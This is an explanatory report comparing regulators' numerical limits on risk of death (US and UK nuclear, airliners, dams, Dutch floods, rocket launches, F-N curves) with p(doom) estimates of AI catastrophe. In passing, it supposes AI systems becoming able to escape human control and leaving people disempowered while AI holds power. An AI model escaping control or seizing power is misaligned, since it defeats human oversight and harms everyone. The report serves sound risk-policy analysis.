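# What probability of catastrophe moves governments to act, and what existing risk thresholds imply for AI

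## What is a risk threshold, and what is a p(doom) figure?

A risk threshold is a stated combination of probability and severity of harm that is considered unacceptable or that requires someone to act. Regulators have set such thresholds for nuclear reactors, aircraft, flood defences and chemicals, and they usually limit a member of the public's chance of death to one in ten thousand a year or less. A p(doom) figure is one person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Published figures range from about zero to more than 99 percent, and many prominent researchers and executives give numbers above 5 percent. Compared directly with regulators' limits, figures that high would put AI already far beyond anything a safety regulator would permit. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what each number measures, what period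 it covers, and who must do what when a hazard crosses the threshold.

### Frequencies and credences

Safety regulators use "risk" to mean both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, whereas in everyday speech it often means only how bad. In its glossary entry *Risk*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats risk as the combined answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a stricter definition in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), where risk is the probability that a specified bad event will happen in a specified period. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies the idea to AI. Its sample threshold would forbid a system that increased, by more than a given number of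 percentage points, the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

All of these definitions need a probability, which can mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: the support that evidence gives to a claim, a person's degree of confidence in it, and a physical feature of the world, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay. For regulation, the most important distinction is between a frequency, which somebody has counted or modelled, and a credence, which is a person's degree of belief expressed as a number.

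The simplest frequencies come from counting. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who found from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation.

Reactor accidents are too rare for that, so engineers estimate their frequency from the failure rates of components and the people who operate them. They work out which combinations of failures would release radioactive material, and how much. Then they estimate where the wind would carry it and what dose a person at a given spot would receive, and add up the results over all the important failures. This is called probabilistic risk assessment. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC, describe it as essentially a modelling method, whose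 use has to be justified now that there is experience from real accidents such as Fukushima.

A person can hold a credence without records or a model. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares a p(doom) of 20 percent to thinking that a sports team has a 20 percent chance of winning. Someone who thinks so might accept a bet against the team at 4 to 1 odds, even if the team has never played its opponent. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) pair relative frequency with random variation and subjective probability with lack of knowledge.

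In practice, official risk figures draw on both observed frequencies and expert judgement. HSE's 1992 revision includes a table of major accidents in Great Britain, with the basis for each figure. The estimate that a fire kills ten or more people about once a year comes from experience. The chance of an air crash killing 500 people, 1 in 1,000 a year, is scaled down from very limited world experience. For the industrial complex at Canvey Island, on the Thames, the chance of an accident causing more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries is 1 in 5,000 a year, based on what HSE calls a complex set of expert judgements. HSE used these numbers while warning that some might be too pessimistic by a factor of up to ten.

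So regulators do rely on judgement, but the judgement in the Canvey figure was built on data about component failures and chemical accidents elsewhere, and a second team of engineers could dispute it piece by piece. A p(doom) figure may have a careful argument behind it or none, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a hazard kills a given person, usually stated per year. The figure only makes sense for a defined group. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average of one death per twenty million people would be meaningless because very few people hang-glide. For those who do, HSE's tables put the chance of death at about 1 in 670 a year.

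Societal risk is the chance per year of an event that kills at least a given number of people. Analysts often draw it as a curve, with the number of deaths on one axis and the yearly chance of at least that many on the other. Regulators want to measure both individual and societal risk because two sites can have the same individual risk but different societal risk. Suppose 1,000 people live beside each of two factories. The first leaks a chemical that gives each neighbour, independently, a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year. The second leaks nothing, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 1,000. The individual risk is identical, and so is the expected number of deaths, one per century, but only the second factory could kill all its neighbours in a single event.

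HSE treats the second case separately because a single disaster destroys property, disrupts political life, and raises questions of public accountability that the same number of scattered deaths would not. It also notes that people are more averse to deaths that happen all at once.

The two measures are equal for an event that would kill everybody, because each person's individual risk from it is the probability of the event. Someone who assigns a 5 percent probability to human extinction within a given period is therefore also assigning a 5 percent chance of dying from that cause to every living person who would otherwise survive the period. That figure can be compared with limits of either type.

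### Comparing figures that cover different periods

Most regulatory limits are yearly, but most p(doom) figures cover a decade or a century, or have no time frame. Comparing them requires a conversion, which usually assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the danger is the same every year for as long as it lasts.

If the yearly hazard is h, the chance of getting through T years unharmed is e^(−hT). That has to equal 1 − P, where P is the stated probability of catastrophe over the whole period. Solving for h gives:

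h = −ln(1 − P) / T

A 10 percent chance within ten years is about 1.05 percent a year. A 5 percent chance between 2026 and 2100 is about 0.07 percent a year, or roughly 1 in 1,400. Dividing the probability by the number of years gives nearly the same answer for small probabilities, but not for large ones. A 50 percent chance over ten years is a hazard of 6.9 percent a year, whereas division gives 5 percent. An annual hazard of 1 in 10,000 from 2026 to 2100 adds up to a total probability of about 0.7 percent.

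Constant hazard is a reasonable assumption for lightning, or for a reactor whose design and operation change slowly. Regulators sometimes average risks that are not constant. HSE, for example, spread radiation workers' cancer risk over their years of exposure to compare it with the risk of sudden death in other trades, although the cancers would mostly come late in life. The assumption is much weaker for AI. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, many AI leaders and researchers believe the danger grows with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what people can do. On that view, the hazard might be close to zero while systems are weak, high for a few years after they become able to escape control, and low again if people learn to manage them.

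| Stated chance | Period | Yearly hazard if constant | Yearly hazard if it all falls within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 2026 to 2100 | 0.07% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 10 years | 6.9% | 13.9% |

In the second row, the same 5 percent risk is concentrated in five years, which makes the yearly hazard in that period about fifteen times the long-run average. A regulator who used the average would be too strict for most of the century and far too lenient during those five years. For a risk this concentrated, the total probability over the whole transition is probably a better guide than any yearly rate, but existing limits are rarely written that way.

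Some of the difficulty comes from combining two probabilities in one number. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposes splitting the figure into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 percent likely by a certain date, and that catastrophe would follow in 20 percent of those cases, has an overall figure of 10 percent. A government deciding whether to license a particular AGI project would care more about the 20 percent figure.

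### Limits and triggers

People often use "threshold" to mean either a limit on how risky an operator's activity may be or a trigger for government intervention.

The Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal surges, illustrates the difference between a limit and a trigger. Its specification required that the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it be less than 1 in 1,000. This limit determined how high the engineers had to build. The trigger would be the chance of a flood that persuaded the government to pay for a barrier in the first place, which the specification doesn't give. The two could differ greatly. A state may require extreme safety of an industry it already licenses while tolerating a much larger danger that no agency yet has the job of controlling.

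So a p(doom) figure above the limit for a nuclear plant shows that AI would fail a test the law applies to nuclear plants, but not that any government must or will act.

AI companies also have triggers for action. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds, which name an ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once an AI system has it. Applying a capability threshold doesn't require an estimate of probability. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions about safeguards alone, and recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

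### Four decision rules

Governments turn evidence about risk into action in several ways, and a probability does a different job in each.

Under a fixed limit, the regulator names a level of risk and forbids activities above it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two levels. No ordinary benefit can justify an activity whose risk is above the tolerability limit, while the regulator asks for no further reduction once the risk is below the broadly acceptable level. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for further precautions until the expense is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE wrote the scheme for nuclear power, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended it to other industries in 2001. In 2025 HSE was moving the framework onto its website and did not intend to change its principles.

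Under US workplace safety law, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can regulate a toxic substance only if it first shows that workers currently face a significant risk and that its rule would reduce that risk. The possibility of harm alone is not enough. This requirement is a trigger in the strict sense, and the agency has to be able to defend its risk estimate in court.

Cost-benefit analysis sets no fixed threshold. Officials multiply each possible loss by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with the cost of prevention. To include deaths, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government assigns to small reductions in risk that together avoid one expected death. If that value is $10 million, removing a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from a million people would avoid ten expected deaths a year and justify spending up to $100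 million a year. A credence is easy to use in this calculation, arguably too easy. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that multiplying even a vanishingly small probability by the stakes of human extinction produces a number large enough to outweigh every other consideration.

Precaution requires the least evidence. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a treaty-like statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The rule can be applied without a probability estimate, which makes it attractive for a danger nobody can measure. But it gives little help in deciding which unproven dangers to take seriously, or how much to give up to avoid them.

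### The origin and meanings of "p(doom)"

The term p(doom) borrows its notation from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Its first known use appears to be a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left on the web forum LessWrong in May 2009. Tyler was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general, and wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). The term circulated as an in-joke among rationalists, an online community interested in probability and reasoning, and reached a wide public in 2023, when researchers signed an open letter on the dangers of AI.

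P(doom) has never had an agreed definition. King (2024) complains in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the same expression can mean the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200 years. Some people count only catastrophes from AI systems with the wrong goals, while others include human misuse of AI. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* points out that the word "doom" leads some readers to take the figure as the chance that catastrophe is already inevitable, when speakers usually mean the chance that it happens.

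The widest disagreement is over which outcomes count as doom. According to Axios, different speakers have in mind human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Part of the confusion comes from the older term "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined to cover both the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth and a permanent, drastic reduction of its potential. That definition includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but AI systems hold power, but many people who use the word "doom" would leave it out. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80 percent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is far too small to settle the usage, but the respondents disagreed even though they discuss the subject by choice.

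A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes two speakers who define "doom" differently. One counts disempowerment as doom and reports a p(doom) of 90 percent. The other thinks disempowerment is even more likely, at 95 percent, but reports a p(doom) of 5 percent, having taken the question to be about everyone dying. Their figures differ by a factor of eighteen even though they hold nearly the same view of the future.

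The differences are even larger for a regulator, because limits on societal risk are based on the number of deaths. Extinction would exceed any of them. Disempowerment might in principle kill nobody, in which case the limits would not cover it, however terrible it was. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would exceed every societal limit, but a forecaster who follows Bostrom's definition could leave it out of p(doom) on the grounds that the survivors would eventually recover.

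## What numerical limits have regulators set on the risk of death?

Regulators have mostly set their limits by taking the death rate from a familiar risk, such as work or road traffic, and allowing a new hazard to add some fraction of it. For members of the public, limits on the yearly risk of death in nuclear power, industry and flood defence range from 1 in 10,000 down to about 1 in 2 million. Aviation and spaceflight regulators instead set limits per flight-hour or per launch. The consequences of exceeding a limit also vary widely. An airliner that fails the test can't be certified, but a US reactor that misses its safety goal may keep running.

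### Starr's argument from accepted risks

The best-known defence of this way of setting limits is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 article in *Science* by the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the dangers and benefits of its established technologies. If so, accident statistics show what level of risk people accept, and a regulator can hold a new technology to the same standard. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference.

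For each activity, Starr calculated the deaths per person-hour of exposure and compared them with a dollar estimate of the benefit. He based the estimate on what participants spent for a sport or hobby, and on the contribution to people's income for something like electricity. He drew three conclusions. People accepted voluntary risks, such as skiing, that were about a thousand times greater than involuntary risks with the same benefit. The risk they accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. And they seemed to judge other dangers against the ordinary death rate from disease, about one death per million person-hours.

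The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes a 1981 proposal in which Starr applied the idea to reactors. His upper limit was a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person, about equal to the risks of routine living. Designers would aim far lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards, to allow for errors in the estimates. Starr also expected owners to do much of the safety work out of self-interest, since an accident that hurt nobody off-site could still destroy a very expensive plant.

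### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set no numerical limit on reactor risk. It required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to decide what that meant. Engineers had no method for calculating the overall risk of a reactor until the government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. In 1973, before that method existed, the regulator's staff proposed that a serious accident, meaning one that exceeded certain radiation doses, should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The agency's outside advisers proposed the same frequency in 1976, but they defined a serious accident as one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

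After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC published trial goals in 1983 and, after a two-year evaluation, adopted the Safety Goal Policy Statement in August 1986.

Under the policy, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risks its neighbours already run. The NRC applies that fraction to two causes of death separately:

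Accidents: about 5 in 10,000 a year × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million a year

Cancer: about 2 in 1,000 a year × 0.001 = 2 in 1 million a year

The accident figure limits the risk of prompt death (from acute radiation soon after a release) for the average person living within a mile of the site. The cancer figure applies to people within ten miles. Both conversions use US death rates from the 1980s, and nobody has recalculated them since.

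The NRC took the background death rates from statistics, but the commissioners who run it chose the 0.1 percent ratio by judgement. Many people in the industry had argued for 1 percent. The commissioners considered the lower ratio small enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about it. They added that a plant exceeding the ratio would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk.

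The NRC also excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from the 1983 version of the goals, on the grounds that there was no basis for measuring those risks. No goal covers contaminated land or property damage either, although NRC staff raised the subject in 1997, in 2000 and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The cancer goal is an average over individuals and does not take account of the total number of deaths, so a plant near a large city has the same limit as one in open country.

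### Working targets for reactors

A risk of 5 in 10 million is too small to observe, so it has to be calculated, which requires predicting the weather, the evacuation and the health effects as well as the accident. NRC staff therefore work mainly with targets for what happens inside the plant.

The target for core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats badly, is less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A fleet of a hundred reactors that just met this target would average one such accident a century. The NRC included the target in its 1983 trial goals and dropped it from the 1986 statement. In 1990, however, the commissioners called it a "very useful" benchmark, and the staff have used it since.

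A target for radioactive releases proved harder to set. In 1986 the commissioners suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but they didn't define the term. The staff spent several years trying to define it. The commissioners let them stop after they found, by 1993, that any workable definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent.

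In 1997 the staff proposed a target for large *early* releases instead, those that happen before people nearby can evacuate. They worked backwards from existing plant studies to find a frequency that would keep prompt deaths within the goal, and set the target at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. This target is consistent with the goal if such a release would kill about one in twenty of the people living within a mile.

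In 1990 the NRC commissioners decided that risk calculations were too uncertain for the staff to treat the US goals for core damage and large releases as licensing requirements. A plant that complies with the ordinary regulations on design and operation is presumed to be safe enough. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of safety rules across industries, describes the figures as levels that operators must demonstrate, which the NRC history contradicts.

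The targets also matter in two other kinds of decision. When NRC staff want to order an improvement to an existing plant beyond what adequate protection requires, they have to show that it would make the plant substantially safer. Cutting the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 or more clearly qualifies, but the staff must also show that the gain justifies the cost. When an operator asks to change a plant whose risk is already above a target, the NRC expects the change to reduce the risk or leave it the same.

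Newer designs do much better than the targets. In the 1990s reactor makers aimed for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000. The commissioners praised that goal but refused to make it a requirement. France does use 1 in 100,000 as its threshold, according to Behrens and Özcan.

### Have the 2025 order and later rules changed the US goals?

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC. The order gave the agency nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and eighteen months to finish it, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The rules completed by the end of October 2026 had not replaced the 1986 goals.

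Part 53, the new rule with most bearing on the health goals, began before the order. It is an optional licensing route for new types of reactor and grew out of a 2019 law. While drafting it, NRC staff proposed using the health goals as one of several performance standards, which would have given them legal force for the first time. The agency changed this proposal before issuing the final rule in 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. Applicants must instead demonstrate safety with "comprehensive risk metrics" acceptable to the NRC, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the final rule for lacking a clear definition of "safe enough", because it refers to the health goals without making them binding.

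In October 2026, the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order itself (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). The change lets companies support a licence application with test data and analyses from military and Energy Department demonstration reactors, but the NRC still judges the safety of the commercial design for itself.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed larger changes, with new rules for almost every stage of a reactor's life, from design approval to decommissioning. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reported that a companion proposal on radiation would keep the existing scientific model of how radiation causes harm but remove the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". A fixed dose limit would remain, but the duty to go below it where possible, which is central to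 the British system, would end. A timetable by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) put the final radiation rule in February 2027, about three months after the order's deadline.

### The British limits

Britain's figures came out of public inquiries into nuclear power stations. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that Parliament and the public could debate them. HSE published them in a document in 1988, which it revised in 1992.

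HSE set the tolerability limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, after finding that this was around the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coalface and roofers faced risks near that level. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced higher risks.

HSE then reasoned that members of the public, who neither choose the risk nor are paid to take it, should have at least ten times more protection. The resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, for the person most exposed to any large industrial plant, happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The broadly acceptable level, 1 in a million a year, was about the chance of being electrocuted at home. HSE judged that a risk of this size doesn't worry people or change how they behave.

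According to the same document, a 20-year-old British man had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year from all causes. A job at the worker limit would more than double that chance, and living beside a plant at the public limit would raise it by about 11 percent. A risk at the broadly acceptable level would raise it by about 0.1 percent. The NRC chose the same fraction but applied it to accidents and cancer separately.

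HSE has a stricter figure for new nuclear stations. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, thought the public limit there should be 1 in 100,000. HSE refused to apply this limit to all of industry but adopted it as a benchmark for new reactors because it was "broadly achievable and measurable" for them. The benchmark therefore depended on what engineers could build as well as on what risk people would tolerate.

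HSE normally forbids an activity if its risk is above the tolerability limit. Below the limit, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose 500 people live near a chemical works, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of being killed by it, and a £3 million barrier would halve that risk. Over forty years, the barrier would prevent an expected 0.5 deaths. If officials value a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the barrier. Under the British rule, the operator can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Because the risk is so close to the limit, an inspector would probably insist on the barrier even though it costs three times the benefit.

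The law requires operators to reduce risk, and HSE's numbers are a guide to applying that duty. An operator whose plant's risk is well below the limit can therefore still break the law by neglecting a cheap precaution.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies the scheme to sites that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how companies use the numbers.

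### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation regulators limit the probability of each dangerous failure rather than the risk to each person. They call a failure condition "catastrophic" if it would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard. The regulation for large airliners requires each such condition to be "extremely improbable", which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) interpret in their guidance as a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

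EASA's guidance also gives the derivation. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10 percent of them. Regulators decided that a new design should do no worse, which gave all system failures together a budget of one serious accident per 10 million hours. But nobody could check a design against the total until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the budget equally among them:

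1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

EASA calls the figure of a hundred arbitrary. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions, each at the limit, would have ten times the budgeted risk.

The number looks much stricter than the nuclear limits mostly because it is set per flight hour rather than per year. A passenger who spends 50 hours a year in aircraft that use the whole systems budget has a 1 in 200,000 chance a year of being in a serious accident caused by a system failure. That is one-twentieth of HSE's limit for the public and ten times the NRC's goal for prompt death.

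A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years would fly 90 million hours in total. At the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, a single failure condition would have about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring in that fleet. If all hundred failure conditions were at the limit, the fleet would suffer about nine catastrophes. Manufacturers have to do better than the limit on most systems for the historical accident rate to fall.

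A manufacturer that can't show compliance doesn't get a certificate for the design. The regulation also forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Less serious failures have looser limits. The limit is about 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for "hazardous" failures, which may kill or badly injure a few people, and 1 in 100,000 for "major" failures, which add to the crew's workload or reduce safety margins.

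These rules depend on engineers classifying each failure correctly. In its safety analysis for the 737 MAX, Boeing rated the mistaken activation of MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, as less than catastrophic in normal flight, so the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single failures didn't apply. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS on two aircraft, and the crashes killed 346 people.

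### Dams, floods and rocket launches

Behrens and Özcan point out that the US Congress passed a law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, after several failures. One of these, the collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976, killed eleven people. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that built Teton, later adopted a guideline of 1 in 10,000 for the yearly chance that a dam fails, along with a limit on the expected number of deaths. An agency with 300 dams at the guideline would still have about a 3 percent chance each year that at least one would fail.

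The US Army Corps of Engineers, which drew on British and Australian practice, sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk of death for the person most at risk from an existing dam. Neither agency automatically closes a dam that exceeds its figure. A higher risk estimate strengthens the case for repairs and gives the dam higher priority, and engineers may lower the water level in the meantime.

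Since 2017 Dutch law has begun from the individual. By 2050, everyone living behind the country's main flood defences should have a yearly risk of death from flooding of no more than 1 in 100,000. To turn this into a standard for a dyke, officials estimate what share of residents would get out in time and what share of the rest would drown. If half would escape and 1 percent of those left behind would die, the dyke may fail no more often than once in 500 years:

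1 in 500 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

The Dutch government sets a stricter standard for dykes where a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage. Each stretch of dyke has two values. If its condition falls below the higher value, the local water authority must report this to the government and can start planning to strengthen it. The lower value is the minimum the dyke must meet. Most of the other schemes lack this combination of a limit and an early trigger.

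For rocket launches, the FAA limits the chance of a casualty, meaning a death or serious injury, to 1 in a million per launch for any member of the public. It also limits the expected number of casualties among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch. The reasoning goes back to the early days of the first US missile ranges, when Congress was told that test flights would be no more dangerous than aircraft passing overhead. An operator whose calculated risk exceeds either limit needs a waiver to launch. Because the limits apply to each launch, the yearly risk grows with the number of launches. Someone who lived under the flight path of 100 launches a year, each at the individual limit, would face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death or serious injury each year.

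### Accepted and acceptable risks

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged Starr's assumption that people find the risks they live with acceptable. People may not know how large a risk is, or they may have no better choice, like a miner in a town with one employer. Starr's method also assumes that people want the same trade-offs now that they settled for in the past, and it turns those trade-offs into a standard, however they came about.

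They tested the point by asking 76 members of a civic group in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to rate the benefits and risks of thirty activities and technologies, including smoking, vaccination and nuclear power, and to say how much safer each ought to be. The participants thought most of the thirty were too dangerous, and saw no consistent tendency for the riskier activities to bring greater benefits. If society had already found the right balance, we wouldn't expect either result. The answers partly supported Starr, because the participants were willing to tolerate more risk from beneficial activities and from voluntary ones, but they didn't think existing risks followed those principles.

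A survey of 76 people from one city can't establish what a nation finds acceptable, and Fischhoff and colleagues measured impressions of risk where Starr had used death rates. But the logical objection doesn't depend on the survey, and it applies to some limits more than others. It applies most to HSE's limit for workers, which comes straight from the risks of mining and roofing, jobs that many people may have taken because they needed the money. HSE partly answers the objection by defining "tolerable" as short of acceptable, a risk that people live with for the sake of a benefit and expect the operator to keep reducing. The aviation figure has a similar weakness, because it treats the accident rate of earlier airliners as good enough for new ones. The objection applies least to the NRC's goal, because an addition of 0.1 percent is small whether or not people are content with their existing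 risk.

### The limits compared

| Regime | Limit | Unit | How regulators derived it | If a hazard exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear, prompt death | 5 in 10 million | Per year, average person within 1 mile | 0.1% of ordinary accident risk | No automatic penalty; NRC staff weigh it in judging regulations |
| US nuclear, cancer death | 2 in 1 million | Per year, average person within 10 miles | 0.1% of ordinary cancer risk | Same as for prompt death |
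| US nuclear, core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor-year | Benchmark for accident prevention | NRC expects plant changes not to add risk |
| US nuclear, large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor-year | Worked back from the prompt-death goal | Same as for core damage |
| UK workers | 1 in 1,000 | Per year | Highest risk that large groups of workers ordinarily accept | HSE normally forbids the activity |
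| UK public | 1 in 10,000 | Per year, most exposed person | One-tenth of the worker limit | HSE normally forbids the activity |
| UK public, new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | Per year, most exposed person | Hinkley Point inquiry; achievable in new designs | Station misses HSE's benchmark for new designs |
| UK broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million | Per year | Too small to change people's behaviour | Operator must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable |
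| Airliner systems | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight-hour, each catastrophic failure condition | Past accident rate × 10% ÷ 100 conditions | No certificate for the design |
| US federal dams | 1 in 10,000 | Per year, dam failure (Reclamation) or death of the person most at risk (Army Corps) | Agency judgement; Army Corps drew on UK and Australian practice | Stronger case for repairs; possibly a lower water level |
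| Dutch floods | 1 in 100,000 | Per year, each resident, by 2050 | Minimum protection for everyone behind the main defences | Water authority must strengthen the dyke |
| US rocket launches, individual | 1 in 1 million | Per launch, death or serious injury | Comparison with aircraft overhead | No launch without a waiver |
| US rocket launches, whole public | 1 in 10,000 | Expected casualties per launch | Comparison with aircraft overhead | No launch without a waiver |

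## How much stricter are the limits when one event could kill many people?

Under the British guideline for industrial sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. The traditional Dutch guideline required it to be a hundred times rarer. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the highest frequency officials consider tolerable ranges from about 1 in 10,000 a year for a British chemical works to 1 in 10 million for a Dutch one. Hardly any of these figures are legally binding. No government appears to have adopted a general limit for an event that could kill everybody, although scientists have proposed or used numbers in a few special cases.

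### F-N curves and limit lines

Analysts plot societal risk on an F-N curve, which shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The curve never rises as N increases, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

To judge a site, a regulator draws a limit line on the same graph and checks whether any part of the curve lies above it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general formula for the line:

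F ≤ C / N^α

On logarithmic scales, the line is straight with a slope of −α, and the constant C sets its height. Both lines in the table allow an accident that kills 50 or more people once in 5,000 years.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance, slope −1 | Highest yearly chance, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
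| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 million |

On a line with a slope of −1, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is the same at every point, as the engineer Niels Peter Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*. Ten deaths once in 1,000 years and 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years both average one death a century. Engineers call such a line risk neutral because it treats a death in a disaster as no worse than any other death. A line with a slope of −2 is risk averse. It allows 1,000 deaths only once in 2 million years, an average of one death every 2,000 years.

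### The British criteria

The 50-death point in the table comes from Britain. In 2001, HSE proposed that the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The figure came from the investigations of Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the risk there, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE then applied this political judgement about one area to the rest of the country.

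HSE's societal limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people can be stricter than its individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, even though it allows a higher probability. Suppose 10,000 people live around a chemical works, and a gas leak would kill whichever 50 of them happened to be downwind. If the leak happens once in 5,000 years, each resident's yearly risk is 1 in a million, which HSE considers broadly acceptable, but the works is right at the societal limit.

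HSE described the figure as a guideline and warned that it might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. In later guidance to its inspectors, since withdrawn, HSE drew a line with a slope of −1 through the 50-death point and called the risks above it "uncomfortably high". As a matter of policy, it did not force operators to reduce a risk that was purely societal. It asked them to make cheap improvements voluntarily and hoped they would make larger ones when they replaced old plant. By 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were above the criterion.

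HSE is stricter when safety costs less. Refusing planning permission for homes near a chemical plant costs less than rebuilding the plant, so HSE advises councils against most new housing there if the residents' individual risk would be above 1 in 100,000 a year. That limit is a tenth of the risk it tolerates for people who already live there.

Nuclear sites have a stricter societal target, set out in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has taken over HSE's nuclear work. At a new site, the total frequency of accidents that would kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of what HSE's line would allow. Inspectors need not press for improvements once the frequency is below 1 in 10 million a year.

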